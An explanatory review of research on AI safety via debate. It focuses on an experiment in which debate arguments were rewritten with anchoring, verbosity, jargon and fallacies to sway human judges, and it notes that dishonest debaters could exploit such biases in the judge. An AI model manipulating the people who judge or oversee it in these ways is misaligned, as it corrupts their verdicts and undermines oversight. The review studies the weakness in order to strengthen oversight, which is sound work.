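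Juries are less promising as a remedy for misleading selection. They can cancel out mistakes that vary from judge to judge, but every juror reads the same debate, so none of them sees a passage that both debaters leave out. A diverse jury might include someone who knows enough to suspect that a study is missing, but not when the debate is about a story that no juror has read.

The study also does not test the case that most worries Voudouris and his co-authors, in which a dishonest debater steers the debate towards claims that judges get wrong. These debaters were assigned fixed statements, so they could not choose what to argue for, but a trained debater in a more open format could.

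### The same evidence in a different style

A debater can also win more often by presenting the same evidence differently, and win rates alone can't distinguish this from better selection. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, come closest to separating the two. They generated debates about four detective stories with known culprits. One side accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had most often suspected. The judges had not read the story, and the debaters were instructed not to invent facts.

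For each story, the researchers produced one ordinary debate and 16 altered ones. In the altered debates, they rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a weakness in human judgement and left the other side's words alone. They used four techniques:

- Anchoring changes where facts appear in the argument, because people give too much weight to what they read first.
- Verbosity makes the argument longer and adds another supporting reason.
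- Jargon replaces plain words with technical or legal ones.
- Fallacies introduce faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.

Only jargon and fallacies change neither the evidence nor its place in the argument. Verbosity changes what the debater argues, and anchoring changes the order.

In total, 369 people each judged one debate, with a small bonus for naming the culprit. The researchers modelled the probability that a person sides with the first speaker as

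P = σ(α + βX),

where σ is the logistic function and X is 1 if they altered the first speaker's arguments, −1 if they altered the second speaker's, and 0 if they altered neither. The shift in percentage points is half the difference between the first two cases:

Δ = ½[σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)].

Across all four techniques, Δ was 8.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. If an ordinary debate splits judges evenly, an altered one would split them about 59 to 41 in favour of the altered side. The techniques worked for both the true accusation and the false one, so they made verdicts depend less on the truth.

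The separate estimates were 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None is statistically significant on its own. The experiment therefore shows that manipulating arguments sways people, but it is less certain that style does so when the evidence stays exactly the same. No version kept the style fixed and changed the choice of facts.

The effect may also be larger than these techniques usually produce, because Liu and colleagues regenerated each altered debate until at least one of six model judges moved towards the altered side and none moved away. This resembles best-of-N, since it keeps text that has already swayed a judge. It suggests that even light selection against model judges can find wording that works on people. But the researchers told the debaters which techniques to use, and did not test whether a debater rewarded for winning would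 discover them.

Kovařík and Carey warned that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge, and sensitivity to speaking order may be one. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. By Kovařík and Carey's test, such a large change with speaking order is a bad sign. However, the researchers never swapped the order within a story. The side accusing the culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the second pair may have been harder.

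The 88 judges who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the manipulation may have made them harder to persuade, or judges who already disagreed with an argument may have been quicker to call it biased.

People who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as motive or opportunity. This fits the earlier finding that judges do best when they concentrate on quotes. The pattern may not hold outside detective stories, where a physical clue often reveals the culprit.
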